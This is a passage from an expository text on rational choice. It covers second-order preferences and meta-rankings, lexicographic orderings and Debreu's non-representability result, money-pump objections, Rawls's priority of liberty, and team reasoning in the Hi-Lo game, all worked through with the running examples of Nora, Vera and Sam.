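Someone who claims to have a second-order preference like Nora's must care about her preferences apart from what they make her do. If a preference mattered only because of the act it leads to, wanting a preference for sharing would just be wanting to share. Anyone who wanted that would already have the preference, so no rational person could be in Nora's position. In the table, however, Nora values sharing at 10 if she does it willingly and at 4 if she does it reluctantly, which gives her a reason to want the preference. If her preference made no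 difference to the value of either act, both rows would have equal entries, perhaps 6 and 6 for keeping and 4 and 4 for sharing, and she would have no reason to want to change.

A meta-ranking can also come from a single ideal ordering. Ji imagines an observer, who may be Nora judging herself from outside, with utilities for outcomes that represent the ordering a person ideally ought to have. The observer scores any other ordering by supposing that a person with that ordering chooses once from every possible pair of outcomes, then adding up the ideal utilities of the chosen outcomes.

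We can apply this to Sen's orderings. Four outcomes form six pairs, and a person chooses the best outcome in three of them, the second-best in two and the third-best in one. Suppose the other-regarding ordering is the ideal, with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst.

| Ordering | Score |
|---|---|
| Other-regarding | 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 14 |
| Assurance | 3×3 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3×1 + 2×3 + 1×0 = 9 |

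The scores rank the orderings in the moral order given earlier. Other ideal utilities would change the scores but not this order, as long as they ranked the outcomes the same way. If Nora's meta-ranking has this form, she could replace it with her ideal ordering of outcomes without losing anything. She would then be close to Harsanyi's person, who has one subjective and one ethical ordering.

In 1980, the philosopher Sören Halldén used a rule that ranks one of a person's existing preferences above another if the gap in utility between its two options is larger. For example, a patient who will lose the ability to tell either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice would want to keep his preference for water over gasoline, because the difference in value is greater. Ji points out that the rule assumes the person's preferences are already ideal, so it couldn't represent Nora's wish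 to have a different preference.

Ji argues that what is distinctive about second-order preferences appears only when the set of options changes. In the 2024 model, people care about the act of choosing and nothing else. The value of choosing option x from a set A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v is the ideal utility and r(A) is an option in A that serves as a benchmark. Suppose v is 3 for sharing and 1 for keeping. If Nora's benchmark is the best option available, sharing has a value of 0 and keeping has a value of −2. She can feel guilt but not pride. If her benchmark is the worst option, sharing has a value of 2 and keeping has a value of 0, so she can feel pride but not guilt. Either way, sharing is worth 2 more than keeping, and an observer who watched her choose between the two would learn nothing about the benchmark.

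The aunt's will could have divided the money equally and left Nora no choice. The benchmark would then be the only option, so the value would be 0. If Nora can feel only guilt, she would be content with such a will, and she would prefer it to having a choice if there were any chance that she might keep the money. If she can feel only pride, she would rather have the choice, as people who feel a warm glow do. Ji's 2026 version also lets people care about outcomes, and its axioms identify that preference separately from the second-order preference.

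### Higher levels and conflicts

If Nora can have preferences about her preferences, she can have preferences about those too. She might wish she cared less about being generous, and then have doubts about that wish. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, finds an infinite regress in Frankfurt's original account. She argues that utilitarians don't escape it by assessing all ends by whether they maximise utility, because any end could pass that test in some circumstances. People who used this test would have to revise their commitments whenever circumstances changed. Piper reports Frankfurt's answer that people can still be wholeheartedly committed to their central values if they think they are very unlikely to have to revise them.

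The regress is a problem if a preference needs approval from a higher level before it has any authority. A meta-ranking that merely records which preferences Nora would like to have doesn't need such approval. She can have second-level preferences without third-level ones, as most people probably do. Four outcomes have 24 strict orderings, and those orderings have about 6 × 10²³ strict rankings. A complete third-level ranking would have to order all of those rankings, so nobody could have formed one.

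Conflict between levels is harder to deal with. Nora's meta-ranking favours an ordering that puts sharing first, but her actual ordering puts keeping first. One answer is to give the higher level lexical priority, so that it always wins. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who would enjoy lamb more but chooses the vegetarian dish because she would rather be someone who prefers it. People do act like this, but it doesn't follow that they always should.

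Sometimes there is reason to doubt the second-order preference. Suppose Nora's parents taught her to be ashamed of spending money on herself. After thinking about it, she might decide that there is nothing wrong with wanting to keep the 1,000 and that she would be better off without the wish to be different. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should distinguish the preferences people identify with from those they don't. Nora could identify with her wish to be generous or with her wish to keep the money, so this distinction doesn't always favour the second-order preference.

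A more modest answer is that second-order preferences should influence only acts that change or maintain a person's preferences. On Nora's figures, sharing reluctantly is worth 2 less to her than keeping the money. But practice may make her more willing to share. If she expects one more similar choice, becoming a willing sharer would raise that choice's value to her from 6 to 10, so sharing now is worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of changing her. If she expects ten such choices and their values add up, a chance above 5% is enough.

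This answer is more plausible than saying that higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones, because it explains why Nora's wish matters without implying that it should govern everything she does. It also limits the role of a meta-ranking in Sen's argument. If Nora plays a single game with Sam and it doesn't change her preferences, her wish to have the other-regarding ordering gives her no reason to act as if she had it. Any reason to do so must come from something else, such as what Sen called commitment.

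### Which preferences would it pay to adopt?

MacIntosh examines whether self-interest gives people a reason to change their preferences. He assumes that people can change them before they play, and that each can see the other's preferences but not necessarily the other's choice. On his account, a change is rational if it serves the preferences a person starts with. Nora and Sam both start with the prisoner's dilemma ordering, so we can judge a change by the money it brings.

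Adopting the other-regarding ordering fails this test. If Sam keeps his original ordering, Nora gets $1 by changing hers and $2 by not changing. If Sam changes his, she gets $5 by changing and $7 by not changing. She does better by keeping her original ordering in either case, and so does he. Choosing between the two orderings is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the first.

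The assurance ordering is safer, because Nora would defect against a Sam who hadn't changed. If each player could see what the other did, the ordering would also help Nora, who could get Sam to cooperate by cooperating herself. But MacIntosh rejects it for two reasons. First, Nora would cooperate with an other-regarding player and get $5, when she could have defected and got $7. Second, when choices are secret, two assurance players may still both defect because they don't trust each other.

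Perhaps Nora could keep her original ordering and add a disposition to act as if she had the other-regarding one, but only with people who have the same disposition. This resembles a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought it rational to act on a disposition if adopting it was advantageous. MacIntosh objects that once Sam has seen her disposition and made his choice, it can't benefit her any further. She still wants as much money as possible, so she should now drop the disposition and defect. If she can't drop it, she is forced to cooperate even though cooperating isn't rational.

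Adding new preferences to the old ones doesn't work either. Nora's old ordering would rank defecting alone above joint cooperation, and her new one would reverse them. Declaring the new ordering stronger would put joint cooperation both first and sixth on a list of eight. MacIntosh concludes that a person with one ordering for outcomes and another for actions is "conflicted, not moral". The earlier table of acts and preferences avoids this, since it ranks each combination only once. But it does so by letting Nora keep the money if she wants to, which wouldn't produce cooperation here.

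Nora must therefore replace her old preferences. MacIntosh proposes that she should prefer, from most to least:

1. to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who always defects or always cooperates
2. that both players cooperate
3. to cooperate with just those people who choose as if their own first two preferences were 1 and 2, unless they have defected or probably will
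4. to be the lone defector against such a person
5. to be the lone cooperator.

If Sam has the same preferences and Nora has no reason to think he will defect, the first preference doesn't apply to him. Cooperating would satisfy the third, while defecting would satisfy only the fourth, so she cooperates. The table shows how much money she would get.

| Nora's preferences | Sam has the prisoner's dilemma ordering | Sam has the other-regarding ordering | Sam has MacIntosh's preferences |
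|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $2 | $7 | $2 |
| Other-regarding | $1 | $5 | $1 |
| MacIntosh's | $2 | $7 | $5 |

MacIntosh's preferences do at least as well as the others in every column, and better in the last, so by her original ordering Nora should adopt them. Once she has, she prefers cooperating with a similar person to her other options, so she never acts against the preferences she has at the time. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) states the general principle that it is rational to have a set of preferences only if having a different set would not satisfy the original ones better. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) extends the approach to other situations in which a person's basis for choosing affects how other people choose.

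The proposal doesn't completely solve the problem of trust. If Nora and Sam each think the other will probably defect, each one's first preference is to defect, so both will defect and both predictions will be correct. MacIntosh's preferences still improve on the assurance ordering, because Nora now cooperates unless she has evidence that Sam will defect, whereas before she needed evidence that he would cooperate.

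Nora's best choice also depends on how well Sam can tell what her preferences are. Suppose he has MacIntosh's preferences and always recognises them in others, but detects a pretender only with probability t. If Nora adopts the preferences, she gets $5. If she pretends, she gets $2 when he detects her and $7 when he doesn't, for an average of 7 − 5t dollars. Adopting them pays better only if t is above 0.4. MacIntosh assumes that players know each other's preferences, which makes t equal to 1.

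MacIntosh admits that people may not be able to change their preferences at will. He also admits that if Nora gives up her desire for money to get more money, it is unclear how getting it can satisfy a preference she no longer has.

Even if the argument succeeds, the preferences it supports differ greatly from those Nora wished for. She wanted to be more generous, but with these preferences she would exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. MacIntosh ranks preferences by what they earn one person, whereas Sen ranked them morally. A moral meta-ranking can be coherent even if self-interest gives nobody a reason to move up it alone. MacIntosh finds it unclear whether Sen thought people should change on their own, since Sen also suggested that they should socialise one another into having, or acting on, better orderings. If a town brought up all its children with the other-regarding ordering,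 each would get $5 from every such encounter instead of $2. Nora can't do that for the town, and if she did it only for her daughter, the girl would get $1 whenever she met someone with the prisoner's dilemma ordering.

### A survey of environmental dilemmas

Reducing pollution often poses the same kind of dilemma. *Environmental dilemmas and policy design* (Pellikaan and van der Veen, 2002) uses a survey to study how people see such problems in the context of the Dutch policy of self-regulation, which relies on citizens to cooperate voluntarily. The survey covered several cases and measured respondents' preference orderings and motives separately.

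The chapter *Consistency of motives and preferences* represents each person's motives by answers on two general dimensions and checks whether those motives are consistent with the person's ordering. The orderings varied widely, which the chapter attributes to different mixtures of motivations, beliefs and social norms. A model that gave everyone the prisoner's dilemma ordering would therefore be wrong about many people, even where the material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

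*Moral commitment and rational cooperation*, a later chapter, connects the survey with Sen. It treats a person's motives and orderings as signs of how far they agree with an "environmental ethos", and compares this with Sen's ranking of orderings by moral considerations. It also uses a narrow test of rational choice, the dominance rule. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four outcomes, six make cooperation dominant, six make defection dominant, and the other twelve, including the assurance ordering, make neither dominant. By this rule, cooperation is rational for someone with Sen's other-regarding ordering, but the rule can't determine an assurance player's choice without an assumption about the player's beliefs.

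The comparison between motives and orderings bears on meta-rankings. Suppose a respondent agrees strongly with the ethos but has the prisoner's dilemma ordering. She may be in the same position as Nora, who wants to keep the money and wishes she didn't, so her answers aren't necessarily inconsistent. A survey with questions only about outcomes or only about moral attitudes would miss this.

Agreement with an ethos is weaker evidence of a meta-ranking than a stated wish to have different preferences. Someone may believe that people ought to fly less without wishing she enjoyed it less. To find her meta-ranking, an interviewer would have to ask which of several preference orderings she would most like to have, or offer her something likely to change her ordering and see whether she accepts.

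A person's ordering may also vary from case to case. Pellikaan and van der Veen distinguish hard cases from easy ones, and consider individual cost, collective gain and how much the activity matters to people privately. Suppose that doing her part gives Nora a warm glow worth 3. Whatever others do, she takes old paint to a depot if this leaves her 1 worse off before counting the glow, but she takes a flight if giving it up would leave her 10 worse off. Her two orderings differ although her values are the same. A meta-ranking of her orderings would therefore have to compare them within each case, since a low-ranking ordering in a hard case may show only that cooperating there involves a large loss. If people's ideals vary less from case to case than their losses from cooperating do, the gap between the ordering they have and the one they would like to have should be widest in the hard cases.

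## Ranking cooperation above or below private goods

When Nora chose between towns, she valued having an extra tenth of the residents join in common work at 4,000 a year. Her friend Vera objects that one shouldn't sell the company of cooperative people, and says no income would persuade her to choose a less cooperative town. But between two equally cooperative towns, Vera would choose the one that gave her the higher income.

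Vera has a lexicographic ordering, which compares alternatives on one criterion first and uses the next only to break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, so "azure" comes before "baby" even though its second letter is z. Vera puts cooperation first, so she ranks Westfield above Eastfield and Eastfield above Northfield. Someone who put income first would rank the three towns in the opposite order. Nora ranks Eastfield highest, so her ordering follows neither rule.

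Most economic theory assumes that people are like Nora. The idea that one can always induce a person to give up some of one commodity for some amount of another goes back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, according to *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989). Anyone who rejects this idea will dislike the βc term, because every value of β sets a rate of exchange between cooperation and private goods. A lexicographic ordering seems to let such a person care about both without setting a rate.

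Vera can compare any two towns, and even the smallest difference in cooperation decides which she prefers. Someone who thought cooperation and income were too different to compare would instead have incomplete preferences, and might be unable to choose between Eastfield and Westfield.

### Debreu's result

Vera's ordering is complete because she can compare any two towns by cooperation or, if they tie, by income. It is also transitive. Suppose she finds one town at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third. The first town then has at least as much cooperation as the third. If it has more, she prefers it. If it has the same amount, all three towns tie on cooperation, and the first has at least as high an income as the third, so she finds it at least as good.

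With only three towns, a utility function can assign 3 to Westfield, 2 to Eastfield and 1 to Northfield. But when both quantities can vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent Vera's order. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces the standard example to Gérard Debreu, who showed this in 1954. The proof uses only two incomes, say 40,000 and 50,000, and a level of cooperation c that can be any number from 0 to 1.

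1. Suppose that some utility function does represent Vera's ordering.
2. At each level of c, she prefers 50,000 to 40,000. The function must therefore give the higher income a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
3. Gaps at different levels can't overlap. If one town has even slightly more cooperation than another, she prefers it with 40,000 to the other with 50,000, so its whole gap lies above the other's.
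4. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Pick one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, each level of c now has a fraction of its own.
5. But there aren't enough fractions. One can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, whereas Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list contains every number between 0 and 1. So the function in step 1 can't exist.

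However narrow the gaps are, the number line has room for only as many separate ones as there are fractions.

Vera's ordering violates the continuity axiom. For sure outcomes, continuity means that if a person prefers one alternative to another, sufficiently small changes to either don't reverse her preference. Vera prefers a town with 70% cooperation and an income of 50,000 to one with 70% and 40,000, but if cooperation in the first town falls by any amount, she prefers the second. Debreu also proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ordering of such quantities always has a utility function. Vera's ordering is complete and transitive, so it lacks only continuity.

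People who accept trade-offs can also have preferences that no utility function represents. Banerjee gives the example of a car buyer who scores cars on a mix of safety and mileage, then uses mileage to break ties. He states another example only as a pair of formulas, x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). These would fit someone who ranks divisions of money between two people by the total, then ranks equal totals by how evenly the money is split. On the second formula, a split of 10 and 10 scores 5, and a split of 15 and 5 scores 3.75. This ordering has no utility function either, although it allows one person's gain to make up for the other's loss.

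### Three orderings in the ten-person game

The ten-person game has only twenty outcomes for each player, so Debreu's result doesn't apply and every ordering of those outcomes has a utility function. The table shows what happens if all ten players share one of three lexicographic orderings.

| First criterion | Second criterion | When a player contributes | Contributors in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
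| Level of cooperation | Money | Always | All ten |
| Money | Level of cooperation | Never | None |
| Whether c reaches 0.6 | Money | If exactly five others do | None, or exactly six |

When cooperation ranks first, Vera contributes at any private cost, because her contribution raises c by a tenth. If contributing cost 50 instead of 5 and still paid 1 to each player, all ten would contribute and each would lose 40, but they would all still prefer this to nobody contributing. Group size doesn't matter either, so in a group of a million she would pay any sum to raise c by a millionth.

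At the original cost of 5, an observer couldn't tell her apart from someone with the tradeable βc term and a β of 41. Moving up one level of cooperation costs a player at most 4, and a β of 41 makes each level worth 4.1, so both people rank all twenty outcomes the same way. They differ only when the cost rises, and at a cost of 6 the person with a β of 41 stops contributing.

A player who ranks money above cooperation never contributes, because contributing always costs 4 on balance. The desire for cooperation affects the choice only if a subsidy exactly offsets that loss. If the town paid contributors 3.99, nobody would contribute, but at 4.00 everybody would.

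The threshold ordering has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which exactly six people do. If nobody contributes, one person acting alone would lose 4 without bringing c to 0.6. If six people contribute, none of them will stop, because c would fall to 0.5, and none of the other four will start, because they would lose 4 when the threshold has already been reached. No other number is stable, because any contributor could stop and save 4 without affecting whether the group reaches the threshold.

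The six contributors receive 1 each and the other four receive 6 each. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and the players' preferences don't determine which six contribute. All ten do better than if nobody contributed, but the contributors would do better still if all ten contributed, since each would then get 5.

A threshold ordering is also less extreme than it looks, because in this game a bonus of more than 4 for reaching the threshold would rank the outcomes the same way. Even if money could vary continuously and without limit, a utility function could represent the ordering, because the first criterion has only two levels. The function could map all amounts of money to numbers between 0 and 1, preserving their order, and add 1 whenever c is at least 0.6.

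### Two attitudes to risk

People who rank sure outcomes in the same lexicographic order may disagree about gambles. Let k be the number of people who cooperate, and let x be a quantity of private goods that is at least 0 but less than 1. The sum k + x ranks sure outcomes with cooperation first, because private goods cannot make up for the loss of one cooperator. For instance, four cooperators and no private goods score 4, while three cooperators and 0.9 of private goods score 3.9.

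Now suppose Vera can have three cooperators and 0.9 in private goods for certain, or a gamble that gives her four cooperators with probability p and three otherwise, with no private goods either way. If she maximises the expected value of k + x, the sure option is worth 3.9 and the gamble is worth 3 + p, so she takes the gamble only if p is above 0.9. At a probability of one half, she chooses the private goods, even though she would never accept the certain loss of a cooperator in exchange for them.

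She could give cooperation more weight by maximising the expected value of 100k + x, in which case she takes the gamble whenever p is above 0.009. However large the multiplier, she turns the gamble down if p is small enough. With any such multiplier, her preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including continuity for lotteries, even though they rank sure outcomes lexicographically.

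If Vera also refuses to give up any chance of another cooperator in exchange for private goods, she needs a different theory, lexicographic expected utility. She first compares the expected number of cooperators, which is 3 for the sure option and 3 + p for the gamble, and considers private goods only when those numbers are equal. She therefore takes the gamble at any probability above zero. This seems closer to what people mean when they say that something isn't for sale, but it is a much stronger commitment than ranking sure outcomes by cooperation first and private goods second.

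### Lists of utilities

The general theory gives each lottery a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. According to Nakamura, a decision theorist at the University of Tsukuba, Melvin Hausner was the first to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in this way, in 1954. The extension drops the continuity axiom but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. Blume and colleagues state that, when the number of possible outcomes is a finite n, a person's preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if a list of at most n − 1 utility functions represents them. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected value on the first function. If two lotteries tie, she compares them on the second, and so on.

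The proof sketch is geometric. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of all the outcomes except the last, whose probability follows from the others. We draw an arrow from each lottery to every lottery that Vera prefers to it. Under independence, an arrow that marks an improvement in one place marks an improvement wherever it starts, so we can move all the arrows to a common starting point. We can then pass a flat surface through that point so that every arrow lies either above the surface or within it. The first utility function measures how far an arrow rises above the surface. It is zero for arrows within the surface, so we repeat the procedure there to get the second function. Each round uses up a dimension, so the list of functions is finite. If preferences are continuous, no arrows lie within the first surface, and one function is enough.

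Vera's gamble involves three possible outcomes, so she needs at most two functions, and k and x are enough. Her choices don't completely determine the second function, which could be x + 100k instead of x. She uses it only when two options have the same expected k, so the extra term has the same expected value for both.

Peter Fishburn later gave a more direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. A preference interval is the step from a less preferred lottery to a more preferred one. Fishburn used all but one of Hausner's axioms to sort these intervals into classes, and showed that the classes account for the levels of the hierarchy. For Vera, the step from three cooperators to four is in a different class from the step from 0 to 0.9 in private goods, because she values even a tiny chance of the first more than all of the second. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), Shakerinava,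 Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend Hausner's result to sequences of decisions that earn a reward at each step. They identify a condition under which the reward must be two numbers instead of one.

The theory can represent many safety-first policies. In an example that Blume and colleagues take from the economist John Chipman, an investor's first function is 0 if she goes bankrupt and 1 if she doesn't, and her second is her wealth. She minimises the probability of bankruptcy and, among equally safe portfolios, maximises her expected wealth. A player with the threshold ordering would similarly maximise the probability that c reaches 0.6 and consider money only when that probability is the same either way.

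In the ten-person game, this policy leads everybody to contribute if people may act by mistake. Suppose nobody else plans to contribute, but each of the nine others has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so by mistake. Vera's contribution makes the difference if exactly five of them do, which has a probability of about one in 8 × 10²⁷. Because that is more than zero, she contributes. If people who plan to contribute may also fail to do so by mistake, the same reasoning applies whatever the others plan. The equilibria with no contributors and with six therefore both disappear. The players still care about money, but it never affects their choices in this game.

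### Can someone exploit Vera?

An ordinary money pump doesn't work on Vera, because her preferences aren't cyclic. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson looks for a way to exploit people who violate continuity, but he admits that his scheme is only almost a money pump. He considers two cases, the Lexi-Optimist and the Lexi-Pessimist.

In the first case, Vera has three cooperators and 0.9 of private goods, and a broker offers her a one-in-a-million chance of a fourth cooperator in exchange for 0.5 of those goods. She accepts, and she would give up the same amount for any smaller chance. The broker thus collects a fixed payment and will almost certainly never have to provide anything. In the second case, a person gives up a fixed amount to remove a risk, however small.

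Gustafsson suggests that rational people don't let themselves be exploited even in this limiting sense, though he concedes this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps. One might object that the trade makes sense if Vera values a cooperator infinitely more than private goods. He replies that she should then be willing to give up any finite amount of private goods for the tiniest improvement in her chances, which seems fanatical.

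The reply doesn't show that Vera's preferences, though extreme, are inconsistent. The victim of a money pump ends up worse off by her own standards whatever happens, whereas Vera pays for a chance she didn't have before, which by her own standards is worth the price. Blume and colleagues report the view, which also favours Vera, that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave.

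Still, the argument gives us reason to doubt that Vera has the preferences she describes. Gustafsson's example is a person who wouldn't risk any chance of sudden death for a second candy bar. Such a person couldn't cross a road to buy one, and most of us do. If Vera puts cooperation first, she should spend everything she has on leaflets that might persuade one more neighbour to help with the sea wall. If she keeps some money for a holiday, then she is willing to trade some chance of cooperation for private goods, though she may need a lot of them in return.

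### When ties never happen

The second criterion matters only when options tie on the first, and finer measurement makes ties rarer. If Vera compares towns by the exact share of residents who cooperate, two towns will hardly ever tie, so income will hardly ever affect her choice, even though she says she cares about it. She would give up 20,000 a year to live in a town with 70.01% cooperation instead of 70.00%.

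A natural remedy is to ignore small differences. Suppose Vera lets income decide whenever two towns are less than five percentage points apart.

| Town | Cooperation | Income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60,000 |
| B | 66% | 50,000 |
| C | 70% | 40,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C because the first town in each pair pays more and the difference in cooperation is too small to count. But C scores eight points higher than A on cooperation, which is enough for her to prefer C to A, so her preferences form a circle. Gustafsson describes a similar circle in a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar, and so prefers the cup with less, but can taste two extra lumps and prefers the sweeter cup.

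Looking ahead may not protect Vera from losing money. Gustafsson points out that a person who looks ahead would refuse some of the trades in the usual money pump, so he designed one that works on such people. Suppose Vera has a lease in A. A broker first offers to let her keep it for a small fee and end the bargaining there. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for a lease in B. If she refuses again, he will offer to swap it for one in C, and if she refuses a third time, she keeps A for free. Vera works backwards from the last offer, where she knows she would take C over A. At the second offer, she would therefore really be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her first choice is really between A with a fee and B, and she pays the fee, although she could have kept the lease for free by refusing all three offers.

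Rounding works better than ignoring small differences. If Vera rounds each town's cooperation to the nearest 10%, towns at 66% and 74% tie, and income decides between them. Her preferences are transitive again, and because there are only eleven possible levels of cooperation, a utility function can represent them. But the border between one level and the next is arbitrary. A town at 66% beats one at 64% whatever their incomes, even though the larger difference between 66% and 74% is ignored. Vera can avoid this arbitrariness only if the border marks something that matters to her, such as the number of people needed to keep the sea wall standing.

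### Rawls and the priority of liberty

The best-known lexicographic ordering in philosophy is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls proposed two principles for a society's basic institutions. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off. He ranked the first above the second in "lexical" (short for lexicographical) order, so a society may not give up equal basic liberties for any gain in wealth. Rawls was ranking principles of justice, not describing anyone's tastes, but a citizen who accepted his principles could rank societies the same way.

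The main objection to Rawls's priority of liberty is that it is too strict, since it appears to forbid even a slight loss of liberty that would lift many people out of poverty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1973 that Rawls hadn't shown why rational people choosing principles for their society would always put liberty before material gains.

Rawls accepted that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, but defended his own as a good approximation under certain conditions. It applies only once a society is developed enough for people to exercise the basic liberties effectively, so a very poor country may have to put other things first. It also covers a short list of liberties, so a society can satisfy the first principle completely and move on to the second. He argued that if maximising total utility came first instead, nothing ranked below it would ever matter,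 because there would always be more utility to pursue. In a 1981 lecture answering Hart, he replaced the demand for the most extensive liberties possible with one for a "fully adequate" scheme of them. He argued that people need these liberties to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise their own idea of a good life.

The reply turns the first criterion into a threshold, which avoids the problem that ties never happen. It works less well when there is risk. Almost any economic policy slightly changes the probability that a society will one day lose its basic liberties. If liberty's priority applies to chances as well as to sure outcomes, those tiny changes will decide every question of economic policy, just as the one-in-a-million mistakes decided the ten-person game. Anyone who wants the second principle to affect policy must therefore treat some risks to liberty as too small to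 count, which means accepting a trade-off.

### Looking for lexicographic choosers

Lexicographic choice is hard to confirm by experiment, because no experimenter can offer unlimited money. In *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods*, Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001) asked people to choose between pairs of items, which included public goods, private goods and sums of money. The sums ranged from $10 to $700 in one version and from $10 to $9,000 in the other. In both versions, some respondents' choices were potentially lexicographic. The experiment could not settle the matter, because someone who prefers a public good to $9,000 might refuse every sum or might accept $10,000.

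Rosenberger and colleagues also measured nine attitudes to the environment. Their results support the view that people who think in terms of duties towards nature tend to choose by rules that don't let a gain in one respect make up for a loss in another. This makes it more likely that some of the refusals were matters of principle. But people can also give priority to the private side. In a survey of 2,400 Finns aged 18 to 70, lexicographic answers about nature conservation came more often from a commitment to private property rights than from a belief that nature has absolute rights.

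Some lexicographic choices may only be shortcuts. In a study of how people chose between personal computers, two-thirds of the participants followed some kind of lexicographic rule, although only one in five followed the standard one. Presumably few of them thought more memory was worth any price, but it is easier to compare computers on one feature at a time.

Gambles would test for lexicographic preferences better than larger sums would. Suppose a respondent prefers protecting a wetland to receiving $9,000. An experimenter could then offer her a choice between $10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the wetland will be protected. If she takes the $10, she isn't maximising lexicographic expected utility with the wetland ranked first. If she also values every dollar equally and maximises ordinary expected utility, the wetland is worth between $9,000 and $10,000 to her. If she chooses the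 gamble, the experimenter can lower the probability to one in a million and ask again.

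## Cooperation as a way of choosing

Nora and Vera rank towns differently, but each does whatever is best by her own ranking, given what she expects other people to do. Some philosophers and economists think cooperation belongs in this step from ranking to choice. On their view, cooperative people may want the same things as everyone else but decide differently.

### The Hi-Lo game

The main argument for this view uses a game in which the players' interests don't conflict. Nora and Sam each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High, they get 2 each, and if both choose Low, they get 1 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. The last column of the table shows what happens if each also cares about the pair's total and adds it to their own payoff.

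| Choices | Payoff to each | Payoff plus the pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both High | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Both Low | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| One High, one Low | 0 | 0 |

Both High and both Low are equilibria in either column, because a player who switches alone gets 0. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) show in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* that the problem is general. Nora and Sam always receive the same amount, so any weighted average of their payoffs equals the original payoff, and there is no inequality for either to dislike. Fehr–Schmidt and Charness–Rabin social preferences therefore leave the game unchanged.

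High looks obviously right, but it is hard to say why. Nora should choose it if she thinks Sam is more than one-third likely to choose it, and Sam should choose it if he thinks the same about her. Each one's prediction therefore depends on the other's. Colman and colleagues argue that Nora can't solve this problem by starting with a guess. Suppose she guesses that Sam is 75% likely to choose High. High is then worth 1.5 to her and Low 0.25, so she chooses High. But if her reasoning is sound, Sam can follow it too and will certainly choose High, so her guess of 75% was wrong. Correcting it only strengthens the case for High, but a guess of 20% would support Low in the same way.

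A bonus above 1 for the act of choosing High would make High Nora's better choice whatever Sam does. But an economist would first have to decide which choice gets the bonus, and the only reason to pick High is that the pair does best when both choose it. Nora also doesn't seem to have a taste for High itself, since she would choose Low if the payoffs were swapped.

Real people have no difficulty with this game. Colman and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost everyone chose the option that corresponds to High. They also give an example from football. One player can pass left or right, a teammate can run left or right to meet the ball, and the two are more likely to score if both choose left.

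### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning is a proposed explanation of how people solve Hi-Lo. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, describes it as replacing the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" Nora reasons in three steps:

1. She works out how good each combination of choices would be for the group.
2. She finds the best combination.
3. If only one combination is best, she does her own part in it.

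In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so she chooses High. She can find this combination without predicting Sam's choice, so the regress doesn't begin. Michael Bacharach, an economist who developed one of the main versions of the theory, compared this with a group in which a director finds the best combination and tells each member what to do, and the members obey. *Team agency and conditional games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) reports that he called team reasoning "do-it-yourself direction", because each member works out the director's instructions alone.

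The same steps lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In the ten-person game, each contribution raises the group's total by 5, so the best combination is for all ten to contribute, and each team reasoner contributes. In the two-person version, Nora and Sam get $10 in total if both cooperate, $8 if only one does, and $4 if both defect.

But the two games differ in what Nora can gain if she stops thinking as a member of the team and considers only her own payoff. In Hi-Lo, she still has no reason to change her choice, as long as she expects Sam to choose High. In the ten-person game, she could gain 4 by holding back, so she needs some reason to keep thinking as a member. Gold says that the rationality of each person's act derives from the rationality of what the team does together. From this, Nora can work out what to do if she is a member, but not whether to be one. So team reasoning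 gives a more convincing account of Hi-Lo than of the prisoner's dilemma.

People also can't use team reasoning to choose between combinations that tie for best. Suppose Nora and Sam each choose heads or tails and get 1 each if they match. Two heads are as good for the pair as two tails. People who play this game with real coins tend to choose heads, probably because it is more noticeable, but the three steps don't account for that.

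### When people reason as members

The most developed versions of the theory come from Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden. Gold explains that they differ over how people come to act as a group, what goals the group should have, and what its members should do when they aren't sure who else is a member.

Bacharach thought that people reason as members of a group when they see their situation in terms of "we", which he called a matter of framing. He expected people to tend to frame a game this way when individual reasoning could leave them all worse off than in another outcome they could reach, as in the ten-person game, Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma. He didn't think this always happened. In a prisoner's dilemma, Nora might instead notice that Sam could double-cross her, and then she would see two separate people.

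For Sugden, being a member is closer to joining in a shared practice, and it involves reciprocity. Nora has a reason to do her part only if she has reason to believe the others will do theirs. If she doesn't have reason to believe that, she isn't failing the group by holding back.

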